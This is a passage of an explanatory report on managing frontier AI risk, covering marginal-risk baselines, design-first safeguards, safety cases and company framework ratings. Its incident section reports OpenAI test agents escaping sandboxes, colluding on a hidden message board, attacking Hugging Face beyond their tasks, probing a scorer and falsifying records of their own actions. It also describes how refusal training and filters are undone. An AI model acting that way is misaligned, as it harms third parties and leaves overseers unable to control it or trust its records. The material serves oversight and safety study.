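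A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the public may face much the same danger, and the careful developer loses its influence over the industry. But every developer in a close race can make this argument, and if they all acted on it, none would stop. The old pledge also let outsiders predict what Anthropic would do if its safeguards fell short. Under the new rule, they would first have to know how far ahead Anthropic believed it was.

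The policy still has capability thresholds. CB-1 concerns whether a model gives people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 concerns novel chemical and biological weapons that could do far more damage. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

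Both judgements can be true, because a model may help an expert team a great deal without enabling it to create a new kind of weapon. However, "not crossed" sounds more reassuring than the second statement. A government would want to know how much the model raises the team's chance of success and how many such teams exist, whether or not the model crosses the threshold.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Stelling and colleagues credit its September 2025 framework with covering all four risk areas they looked for (weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and automated AI research) and with linking its thresholds to recommended levels of security against theft. But they found that the company describes the levels as points of "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. For the danger that a model might pursue its own aims, the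 framework includes only exploratory levels and no explicit rule for what is acceptable.

Google DeepMind has also made a concession to competition. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it said that whether it adopted the protocols could depend on what other organisations did. According to Williams and colleagues, the company removed that sentence in September but kept a provision that it may adjust a model's security if public models with similar abilities are less well protected.

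### The dispute over marginal risk

These competitive clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a stated baseline. This idea is sound in some cases. For example, if a chatbot explains how a well-known poison works and any search engine returns the same explanation, blocking the chatbot's answer protects almost nobody. Assessors would be wrong to hold the chatbot responsible for every poisoning by someone who had read the explanation.

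The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers frontier safety frameworks most valuable when a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models whose developers publish the weights, but adds that a comparison on release day isn't enough, since users may later remove a model's safeguards. Marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools, is also easier to estimate than total risk, since an uplift study can measure how much a model helps an attacker even if nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack.

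Small increases in risk can accumulate when developers compare each new model with the best existing one. Suppose a criminal group's attacks succeed 25% of the time without AI. Each year a new model raises the success rate by 2 percentage points over the best existing model, and developers regard any increase below 3 points as negligible. After five years the success rate is 35%, although every release stayed below the threshold. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available.

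Williams and colleagues found at least six companies whose frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. A company that wants to relax its safeguards on this basis has to establish that a competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own wouldn't add meaningfully to total risk. The first two are hard to verify from outside, because the competitor may not reveal all its safeguards and may exaggerate publicly what its model can do.

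The last condition often fails even when the company has good information. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice in one in a million conversations, the number of victims depends on how many people use it, and a competitor's equally bad chatbot doesn't protect those victims. OpenAI's April 2025 framework limits the danger somewhat, because the company promised to stay more protective than the competitor and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly.

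*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the whole marginal-risk approach. It gives the example of a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance of a pandemic every month. By a purely marginal standard, that laboratory looks better the more careless other laboratories are. Another example, in the comments, involves three AI developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. With any two of them, the probability of at least one disaster is 96%, and adding the third raises it to 99.2%. Each developer can therefore claim a marginal risk of only 3.2 percentage points, even though its own chance of causing a disaster is 80%.

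Under GAMAB, a new railway system may not be more dangerous than the best existing one, so standards stay level or rise. The competitive clauses instead allow a developer to lower its safety standards towards those of the worst existing model. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it reduce its safety measures because a competitor has killed more people.

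The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer should compare its model with what people can already get elsewhere to see whether refusing a particular question achieves anything. A government needs a fixed baseline from before these models existed to judge whether AI has made attacks too common. Developers should report both comparisons, with the date of each baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that loss of control over AI has no comparable baseline without AI, so the industry as a whole can't excuse that risk by saying the danger already existed.

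### Who decides, and how benefits count

Khlaaf and Myers West base much of their criticism of AI companies on the distinction between estimating a risk, which is a technical task, and deciding whether other people should have to bear it, which is not. They take this distinction from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should only measure the risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much to accept.

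Khlaaf and Myers West, whose main concern is military AI, accuse AI companies and safety organisations of taking over the decision about how much risk is acceptable. They argue that the companies have used fear of an arms race with China, along with speculative existential risks, to replace established safety thresholds with vague claims about capabilities. For example, a company might promise that its model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or saying how unlikely the catastrophe has to be. The companies also borrow terms such as "safety case" from safety engineering, which can give buyers the impression that a model has met the older standards.

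The criticism is strongest where a limit already exists. If a contractor puts a language model into a weapon or a reactor's control system, the system's existing requirements should still apply. Engineers often express these as safety integrity levels, which specify how much a protective function must reduce risk. The lowest level requires a reduction by a factor of 10 to 100, and the highest by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. The cloud agent's monitor and reviewers reduce deletions from 5 a year to 0.1, a factor of 50, but only if they fail independently of each other. That factor alone would put them in the lowest level, and scores on general hacking or biology tests would not change this.

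The charge is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, because companies had no established limit to replace. The aviation limit applies to a defined failure during an hour of flight, and a model with thousands of uses has no equivalent unit. Traditional limits for equipment failure also weren't designed for criminals who choose their targets and adapt. Capability thresholds at least make companies look for dangerous capabilities before release. The companies also don't decide entirely alone, since those that sign the EU's Safety and Security chapter must justify their criteria to the AI Office.

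This reply explains why companies began with capability thresholds, but it doesn't give them the authority to choose how much risk the public must accept. Stelling and colleagues found almost no evidence that companies sought outside guidance or public input on their risk tolerance. Koessler and colleagues, who support capability thresholds, think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the underlying risk limits.

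Britain's nuclear guidelines are a precedent for publishing tolerable levels of risk. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE (1988) did so, which allowed anyone to examine and dispute the proposed levels. No equivalent levels have been published for AI. Raman and colleagues recommend that companies, governments, researchers and civil society set thresholds together, and they prefer setting good thresholds soon to waiting for perfect ones.

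Whoever sets the limit has to decide how to count benefits. Koessler and colleagues leave benefits out of the risk estimate and consider them when choosing the acceptable level of risk. This is clearer than subtracting benefits from harms in a single score, which could make a profitable model appear safe. Ziosi and colleagues caution that cost-benefit analysis works badly when uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to price, as is the case with frontier AI.

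How much risk is acceptable also depends on whether the people exposed to it benefit from the technology and have agreed to the risk. The retailer saves money by using the cloud agent, knows that the agent might delete its orders, and can cancel the contract. Its agreement is a good reason to let it accept a risk of 0.2 deletions a year, or even more. A hospital attacked with the help of a model it has never used has not agreed to the risk, and its patients may gain very little from the model. Someone accountable to those patients has to set the limit that protects them, and it should be stricter than the one a paying customer would accept.

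## Reducing the risk: design first, then safeguards, then warnings

If the reviewers miss 60% of what the monitor missed, the cloud agent will delete about 0.3 live databases a year, which is above the software firm's limit of 0.2. The firm could add another monitor, send its customers a sterner warning, or change the agent to give it fewer chances to delete anything. Under product safety standards, it should try changing the agent first.

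### The order of measures

ISO/IEC give a fixed order of priority for reducing risk:

1. inherently safe design, which removes a hazard or reduces the risk by changing the product itself
2. guards and protective devices, for hazards that design can't reasonably remove
3. information for users about the risk that remains

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the basic standard for machine designers, uses the same three kinds of measure. It defines a design measure as one that works without guards or protective devices.

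*Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) illustrates the difference with a lawn mower. A string trimmer cuts grass without a blade, which removes that hazard. A mower has a blade, but its metal deck keeps hands and feet away, and a switch disengages the blade when the user lets go of the handle. The last measure is to train the user to wear steel-toed shoes.

ISO/IEC base this order on experience: a measure that is part of the product is likely to keep working, whereas even a well-designed guard can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow instructions. For example, a carpenter in a hurry can wedge a saw guard open, but a design that eliminates the blade also eliminates the risk of being cut by it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003) gave the same reason in almost the same words. ISO/IEC also forbid using information as a substitute for design or guards, so a manufacturer can't leave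 a blade exposed and rely on a warning sticker.

Most products need all three kinds of measure, and Hendershot writes that design is usually, but not always, the most reliable. A design change can create a new danger. Early refrigerators used toxic or flammable gases, and in the 1930s manufacturers replaced these with chlorofluorocarbons, which turned out to harm the environment. ISO/IEC warn against reducing one risk in a way that creates another intolerable one. Gipiškis and colleagues note that some measures for managing AI risk can create risks of their own.

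### Inherently safer chemical plants

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, set out the design-first approach for chemical plants in 1977, three years after an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. He called his lecture "What you don't have, can't leak". According to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), Kletz challenged the practice of storing large quantities of flammable or toxic material, and argued that engineers should try to eliminate hazards before adding equipment to control them. Chemical engineers now group the ways of doing this into four strategies:

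- Minimise: keep less of the dangerous material.
- Substitute: use something less dangerous.
- Moderate: use the material in a safer form or under milder conditions.
- Simplify: remove complexity that leads people to make mistakes.

Hendershot describes a European company that used phosgene, a highly toxic gas, to make other chemicals. It produced the phosgene in a separate process and stored many tons of it. The company then developed a process that could make phosgene on demand and feed it straight into production without storing it. This left far less gas that could leak, though the gas was just as toxic.

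Guards such as alarms and valves make the worst leak less likely. Keeping a smaller stock limits how bad that leak can be, even if every guard fails. Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* applies this reasoning to the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where a leak of methyl isocyanate killed thousands of people. The plant made the chemical only as a step towards its final product, so storing it was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used the chemical as soon as it was made, a broken pipe might have released only a few kilograms.

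Dynamite, the standard example of a danger that nobody can remove, began as a safer design. Alfred Nobel made nitroglycerine safer to use by absorbing it in an inert material, which Hendershot counts as a case of moderation. Dynamite can still explode, and because safer designs can leave some danger, engineers call plants "inherently safer" rather than "inherently safe".

The National Research Council adds that the best time for such changes is before a company has chosen its process and built the plant. This is awkward for AI developers because they have to choose the training data before they can test what the finished model can do. By the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, starting again may be extremely expensive.

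### What each level means for general-purpose AI

Ziosi and colleagues apply the same order to AI by starting with the training data and moving outward to the model, the system around it and the wider world. The measures fit the three levels roughly as follows.

| Level | Measures for AI | Common weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Filtering training data, leaving out an ability or a tool, narrowing permissions | Users may supply what is missing; useful abilities may disappear too |
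| Guards | Refusal training, classifiers, tiered access, monitoring, containment | Attackers get around them; they miss dangers they don't recognise |
| Information | Usage policies, documentation of the model's limits | People ignore it or never receive it |

Classifiers are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check a user's request or the model's answer and block dangerous ones. With tiered access, a developer offers a model's riskier abilities only to users it has checked. Containment means running a model where it can reach very little, for example on an isolated network. Containment also matters before release, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test.

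Refusal training is hard to classify as either a design measure or a safeguard. It changes the model itself, as a design measure does, but usually leaves the dangerous ability in place. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study of training data, quotes earlier research that compares this kind of training to a "wrapper" around abilities that a little more training can revive. Refusal training can therefore be removed, which is also the main weakness of safeguards.

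Hendershot separates passive guards, which work by being there, from active guards, which have to detect a problem and respond. A mower's deck is passive and its switch is active. Most guards for AI are active. A classifier, for example, is useless against a request it doesn't recognise as dangerous. Leaving a system without a network connection is passive, so it works even against requests nobody has thought of.

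### Filtering what a model learns

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can keep a model from learning about biological threats by removing the subject from its training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by today's standards for language models. One model was trained on the full data. For the others, a program looked for documents containing at least two suspect terms from a list.

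The strictest filter discarded every such document, removing 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of the data for a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones, which reduced the loss to 4.96% of that data. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation that training did.

The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and used a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. The researchers saw no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge,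 common sense and reading.

Filtering worked much better than other safeguards when the researchers tried to put the knowledge back. With a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't affect them either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful material.

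These results strongly support trying design first, but 10,000 steps is not a high barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful processors, and anyone able to run it could probably run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The test questions and documents they relied on came from a project that cost more than $200,000.

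Filtering also failed to prevent harm from information that someone else supplies. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well, so a model with a search tool could make up for much of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could often find the passage without the model. The model could still save that person time or explain the passage.

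Some researchers have tried to reduce harmful tendencies, such as writing abusive text, by filtering toxic material out of training data. They found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but fails for behaviour that a model can show without special knowledge.

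The study's strictest filter removed about one document in twelve, and the researchers acknowledge that this may affect a model in ways standard tests miss. Their models were also much weaker than frontier models. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn, and experiments on small models can't rule that out.

A model's ability to use supplied information could even be helpful when the developer controls access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use knowledge in a separate database and giving the model access to it only when serving trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get a full answer, while a stranger who tricked the model into cooperating would get little dual-use information.

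### How well the guards hold

Safeguards have improved, but attackers still get past them. In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues report that a public competition in 2025 collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models that seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, were selling at the time. The weakness was therefore common across the industry. The total doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, since that also depends on how many the contestants tried, and newer models may resist attacks better.

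Ziosi and colleagues describe other gaps. Models tend to be less safe in languages with little training data, so a model that refuses a request in English may comply with it in another language. Methods for removing an ability after training work in most situations, but determined users can bring the ability back. Techniques for steering a model while it writes an answer are still brittle and sometimes have side effects.

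Monitoring has a different limitation, because it detects harm without stopping it. If a monitor flags an account on Friday evening that seems to be preparing a cyberattack, and nobody checks the alert until Monday, the attacker has the whole weekend to carry it out. A developer that reports how many attacks its monitor detects should therefore also report how quickly someone responds. Monitors also need updating as users and models change.

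People who defend software have found that safeguards can be too strict as well as too weak. A developer that reports the attacks a safeguard blocked should also report the share of legitimate requests the same safeguard refused.

### Warnings, policies and documentation

ISO/IEC advise that a warning should describe the hazard, the harm it could cause and the consequences of ignoring the warning. They also advise leaving out unnecessary information because it distracts people from what they need to know. "AI can make mistakes" follows almost none of this advice. A hospital would do better to tell patients, "This chatbot sometimes gives adult doses for children. A wrong dose can be dangerous, so ask a pharmacist."

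Documentation helps organisations use a model safely. The hospital can't write its warning unless the developer tells it about the problem with doses. However, Ziosi and colleagues report that published documentation varies widely in quality and that developers often leave the sections on limitations and evaluation empty.

Information does very little against people who intend harm. A criminal won't stop hacking just because a usage policy forbids it. The policy may give the developer clear grounds to close the criminal's account, but the protection then comes from closing the account, which requires monitoring.

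### When the hazard is the useful ability

Filtering suits the risk of biological weapons fairly well because most people never need the knowledge it removes. But a model uses much the same knowledge to find software flaws as to write and repair code, so a developer that filtered out everything useful for hacking would probably end up with a poor programming assistant.

Chemical engineers have the same difficulty with petrol. AIChE, their American professional body, points out that a refinery can't eliminate petrol's flammability, since that is what makes it a fuel. Engineers can still store less of it and choose safer equipment. The closest equivalent for a frontier developer is to keep the model's ability and restrict who can use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking skills.

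Developers of the most capable models therefore depend heavily on guards, which ISO/IEC consider less dependable than design. The standards permit this where design can't reasonably reduce the risk enough, but a developer could use that exception too freely. The chemical stored at Bhopal was convenient rather than essential, and the same may be true of some of a model's abilities. Someone judging a developer should ask which dangerous abilities its customers need, and what else the model lost in tests when the developer tried to leave the others out.

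Design matters even more for a model with published weights, because users can remove most of its safeguards. Once they do, one of the few protections left is that the model never learned certain dangerous skills.

Customers often have design options that developers lack, because they know what they will use the model for. The hospital's chatbot only has to explain bills and appointments, so the hospital could choose a small model with little knowledge of hacking or virology and leave out any tool for changing patients' records. The developer can't make those choices for everyone, because other customers need the knowledge and tools that the hospital doesn't.

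### Redesigning the cloud agent

The software firm has such an option too. Suppose that only 5% of the agent's tasks involve deleting anything, and that the agent currently has deletion rights during all of them. The firm could withhold those rights from the other 95%. If the attempts to delete live data are spread evenly over all tasks, the number that would succeed without the monitor or the review falls from 5 a year to

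5 × 0.05 = 0.25.

With the monitor missing 10% of these and the reviewers missing 60% of what is left, the residual figure falls from 0.3 to

0.25 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.015 deletions a year.

The redesign lowers the residual risk by reducing the inherent risk. The monitor and the reviewers are no better than before, but they have less to catch. The redesign also makes the firm's decision much easier. With the old design, the limit of 0.2 fell inside the estimated range of 0 to 0.5. With the new design, the range is 0 to 0.025, so the firm meets its limit even if the reviewers catch nothing that the monitor missed.

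However, the assumption that attempts are spread evenly is doubtful. In the earlier example, 6 of every 10 attempts happened because a live database was mislabeled. An agent is most likely to make that mistake when its task is to delete databases, and it still has deletion rights for those tasks. Suppose all 6 happen in those tasks and only the other 4, caused by misread instructions, are spread evenly. The redesign then prevents 95% of the 4 and none of the 6, which leaves 6.2 of the original 10 attempts.

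| | Old design | New design, attempts spread evenly | New design, wrong labels only matter in deletion tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions a year without monitor or review | 5 | 0.25 | 3.1 |
| Deletions a year with both | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.186 |

In the last column, the firm barely meets its limit. Before relying on the redesign, it should check its records to see which kinds of task produce the dangerous attempts.

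If most of them come from clean-up tasks, Kletz's other strategies may help more. The retailer could keep its live databases in a separate account that the agent can't enter, so a wrong label would no longer expose customers' orders. It could also replace permanent deletion with a command that moves a database to an archive for 30 days. An engineer might still put a live database in the wrong account, but the archive would give staff time to notice.

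The redesign could also make the agent more likely to use a stolen password, because it would lack deletion rights far more often. The firm therefore has to remove stray passwords at the same time. A strict reader of the standards might call a permission system a guard, since it is software that checks each command. The National Research Council acknowledges that engineers disagree about such borderline cases. For the firm, it matters more that the permission check doesn't depend on the agent's judgement or a reviewer's attention.

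### Defence in depth

One measure is rarely enough to control a serious hazard, so safety engineers use several layers and expect each to miss something. They call this defence in depth. It is also known as the Swiss cheese model, because the layers are like slices with holes in them, and a danger gets through the stack only where the holes line up.

Layered safeguards work best when they have different weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and circuit breaking complement each other for this reason. Filtered models resisted fine-tuning but could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. Circuit breaking stopped models from using such information, but fine-tuning undid it. Models with both measures also resisted some other attacks better than models with only one.

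Another layer of the same kind may add very little. Suppose the software firm keeps its new design, with attempts spread evenly, and considers adding a second monitor instead of human review. If both monitors use the same model, common-cause failure might make the second miss 90% of what the first missed. The second monitor would then reduce the 0.025 deletions that get past the first to 0.0225, whereas the reviewers would reduce them to 0.015. The firm might gain more from a layer that doesn't have to recognise dangerous deletions, such as frequent backups, which reduce the harm from a deletion whatever its cause.

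Each layer also has drawbacks, and these can add up even when the benefits don't. If three filters each wrongly block 2% of legitimate requests, and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, of legitimate requests. A developer that keeps adding similar filters may block more and more honest users while stopping hardly any more attackers.

An attacker can also target the layers one after another. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then gave them the relevant passages, and this combination defeated every defence they tested, including filtering with circuit breaking. Testers who tried only one method at a time would have concluded that filtering and circuit breaking covered each other's weaknesses.

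## Checking the evidence and responding to incidents

The software firm estimates that its redesigned agent will delete 0.186 live databases a year, just under the limit of 0.2. The retailer can't tell whether this is true. The people who made the estimate also built the agent and want to sell it. Somebody outside the team has to examine their reasoning and find out what the firm does when something goes wrong.

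### Safety cases

Engineers in some safety-critical industries set out their reasoning in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has a claim, an argument for the claim, and evidence for the argument. A very short one for the cloud agent might read:

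- Claim: across all customers, the agent will delete at most 0.2 live databases a year.
- Argument: the agent has deletion rights only during clean-up tasks, and the monitor and the reviewers stop most of the wrong deletions it attempts.
- Evidence: the permission settings, records of which tasks led to past attempts, and a test with planted deletions in which the monitor missed 10% and the reviewers missed 60% of those.

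This layout helps a critic find the weak points. For example, the planted deletions may not resemble real ones, and the argument doesn't cover stolen passwords. A full safety case would be much longer, because each part of the argument needs its own support.

Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument typical for frontier AI: that the model lacks a dangerous capability (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the capability (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt harm (alignment). The cloud agent's case is mainly a control argument. Inability arguments become harder to make as models improve, so the developers of the most capable models have to rely more on the other two.

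The known weakness of safety cases is that people arguing that something is safe look for supporting evidence. An engineer who has to finish the case before the launch may test the monitor by planting the kind of deletion it was built to catch, then stop once the results look good. The firm can reduce this bias by giving someone else the same access and enough time to argue that the agent is unsafe. It can also require the case to include every test result that counts against the claim.

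A firm needs a risk estimate as well as a safety case. If the reviewers missed 65% of what the monitor missed instead of 60%, the estimate would be 3.1 × 0.1 × 0.65, or about 0.202 deletions a year, and the firm would exceed its limit. The argument in the safety case would read the same, and if its claim were only that the agent was "acceptably safe", nobody could tell that anything had changed. The firm also needs the safety case to defend the estimate's assumptions, such as the assumption that the agent behaves at work as it does in tests.

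In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. The timing is sensible, since a case written for release comes too late if the model does harm during training or testing. But nobody can test abilities that a model hasn't acquired yet, so an early safety case would have to depend largely on containment, with fixed points at which the developer stops, tests the model and revises the case.

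### Ratings of company frameworks

Several groups have rated the safety frameworks that companies publish. Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. They gave 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion, and listed the passages each score was based on, their reasons and a suggested improvement, so a reader who disagrees with a score can check it.

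The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 for each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practices of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, which may be the easiest area to improve. A company can appoint a risk officer or an auditor without new science, whereas methods for analysing frontier risks are still immature. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal audit.

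Companies also did badly on specific criteria in the other areas. Most scored near zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. On loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do. Many used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and didn't make clear who would make the final decision. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but commitments worded this way are hard to violate.

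The researchers acknowledge that the scores have limits. The scores are based on documents rather than conduct, so a careless company with a detailed framework could outscore a careful one with a vague framework. The criteria also measure whether a commitment is present more than how good it is, and scoring involves judgement.

The ratings, published in December 2025, are also out of date. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators to cover other safety practices as well as the frameworks, but it covers the frameworks in less detail.

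### Who checks whom

Large organisations often divide responsibility for risk among three groups, an arrangement known as the three lines. The people who run an activity manage its risks. Separate risk staff set the methods and challenge the results. Internal auditors, who report to the board, check whether the first two groups do what they claim. At the software firm, the engineers would run the monitor, a risk manager would decide how to test it, and an auditor would check whether the tests were done.

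The separation matters because people are poor judges of their own work. An engineer who spent a year building the monitor will struggle to call it inadequate, and so will a risk manager who has already approved it.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes two bodies that oversee safety at the company. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different parts of OpenAI, assesses whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides higher-level oversight.

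Both are useful, but neither replaces the routine work of an auditor. For example, an auditor might pick 20 security alerts from the past three months and trace who saw each one, what they concluded and whom they told. An audit like that could have been very useful to OpenAI in June 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, a large group of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators published separate reports on the incident, so it is unusually well documented.

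OpenAI had foreseen the general danger. Its report lists unauthorised outbound network activity among the risks its controls were meant to address. OpenAI relied on isolation, running the agents in sandboxes, closed-off virtual computers that should have kept them away from the internet and from one another.

Few other safeguards were active. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. In many training runs and most internal coding work, it already used automated monitors to read models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write while working. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says these monitors did not run on the evaluations involved. It also says OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox. If OpenAI had written a safety case for the evaluations, it would have been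 a control argument that depended almost entirely on the sandbox.

OpenAI had not expected agents with separate tasks to work together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of the model-testing organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway, while others refused.

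The agents also had a reason to look for ways around their tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks were 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A team using the methods for finding hazards could have listed in advance the combination of a model trained to persist, a task that can't be done, and a reward for success.

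Staff and monitoring systems noticed several warnings before anyone stopped the agents.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage still didn't understand its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious activity in the research network | Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation; on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation wasn't required |
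| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline and repaired it; hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, so the final alert came eight days after it began. Hugging Face had already found the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

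Eight days is only one measure of the delay. Agents had regained internet access on 8 July, 11 days before the alert, and a team had seen the first signs nearly eight weeks before the alert. A company that reports how quickly it detects incidents should say which event it counts from.

The decision to restart the evaluation on 7 July was probably the most important one. Responders had repaired the weakness they knew about, but the people in charge hadn't understood that agents were communicating and reaching the internet. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Requiring someone to explain the agents' behaviour, as well as repair the damage, before any evaluation restarts might have prevented the attack.

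OpenAI has since changed its rule for serious alerts. Responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Someone now has to show that continuing is safe, whereas in June someone had to be convinced that stopping was necessary. OpenAI is also specifying who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company made that judgement after learning what the agents had done and making its monitors better at recognising such behaviour. The monitors may do less well against unfamiliar behaviour.

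METR also found that the agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained small successful falsifications. An auditor therefore needs records that the agents can't alter.

### What OpenAI paused and resumed

OpenAI first stopped the evaluation and then blocked it completely on 20 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had done most of the hacking, along with models derived from it. It had never intended to release that model.

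The later pauses affected models that OpenAI did want to release. In August it announced a pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest of these models. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while some other research was "slowly resuming" under new controls. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*.

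These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work without a legal order. But OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them, so the pauses don't show that the conditions were strict enough. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, which helped identify improvements, but METR's investigation did not cover the planned remedies.

### What outside investigators could see

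METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, once to answer their questions and once to give them more complete data. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI chose the dates for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on the last week. The scope excluded earlier events in training and OpenAI's own investigation. A risk manager therefore can't learn from the independent report why the warnings in May and June failed to reach the right people, and outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of that.

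OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where the report notes otherwise. Although it stands by its findings, METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. A plane crash investigator would face the same difficulty if they needed the airline's permission to return.

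Even with these limits, METR's outside analysis offered a different explanation from OpenAI's. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would reject the answers they already had. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

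The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. An Australian parliamentary committee goes further and wants evaluators embedded in AI companies with "employee-like access", according to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary of the committee's final report by the law firm Piper Alderman. An embedded evaluator might have heard about the message board in May. But someone who works beside a company's staff for years may start to think as they do, so evaluators should be employed and paid by a body independent of the company.

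### The Medicare portal

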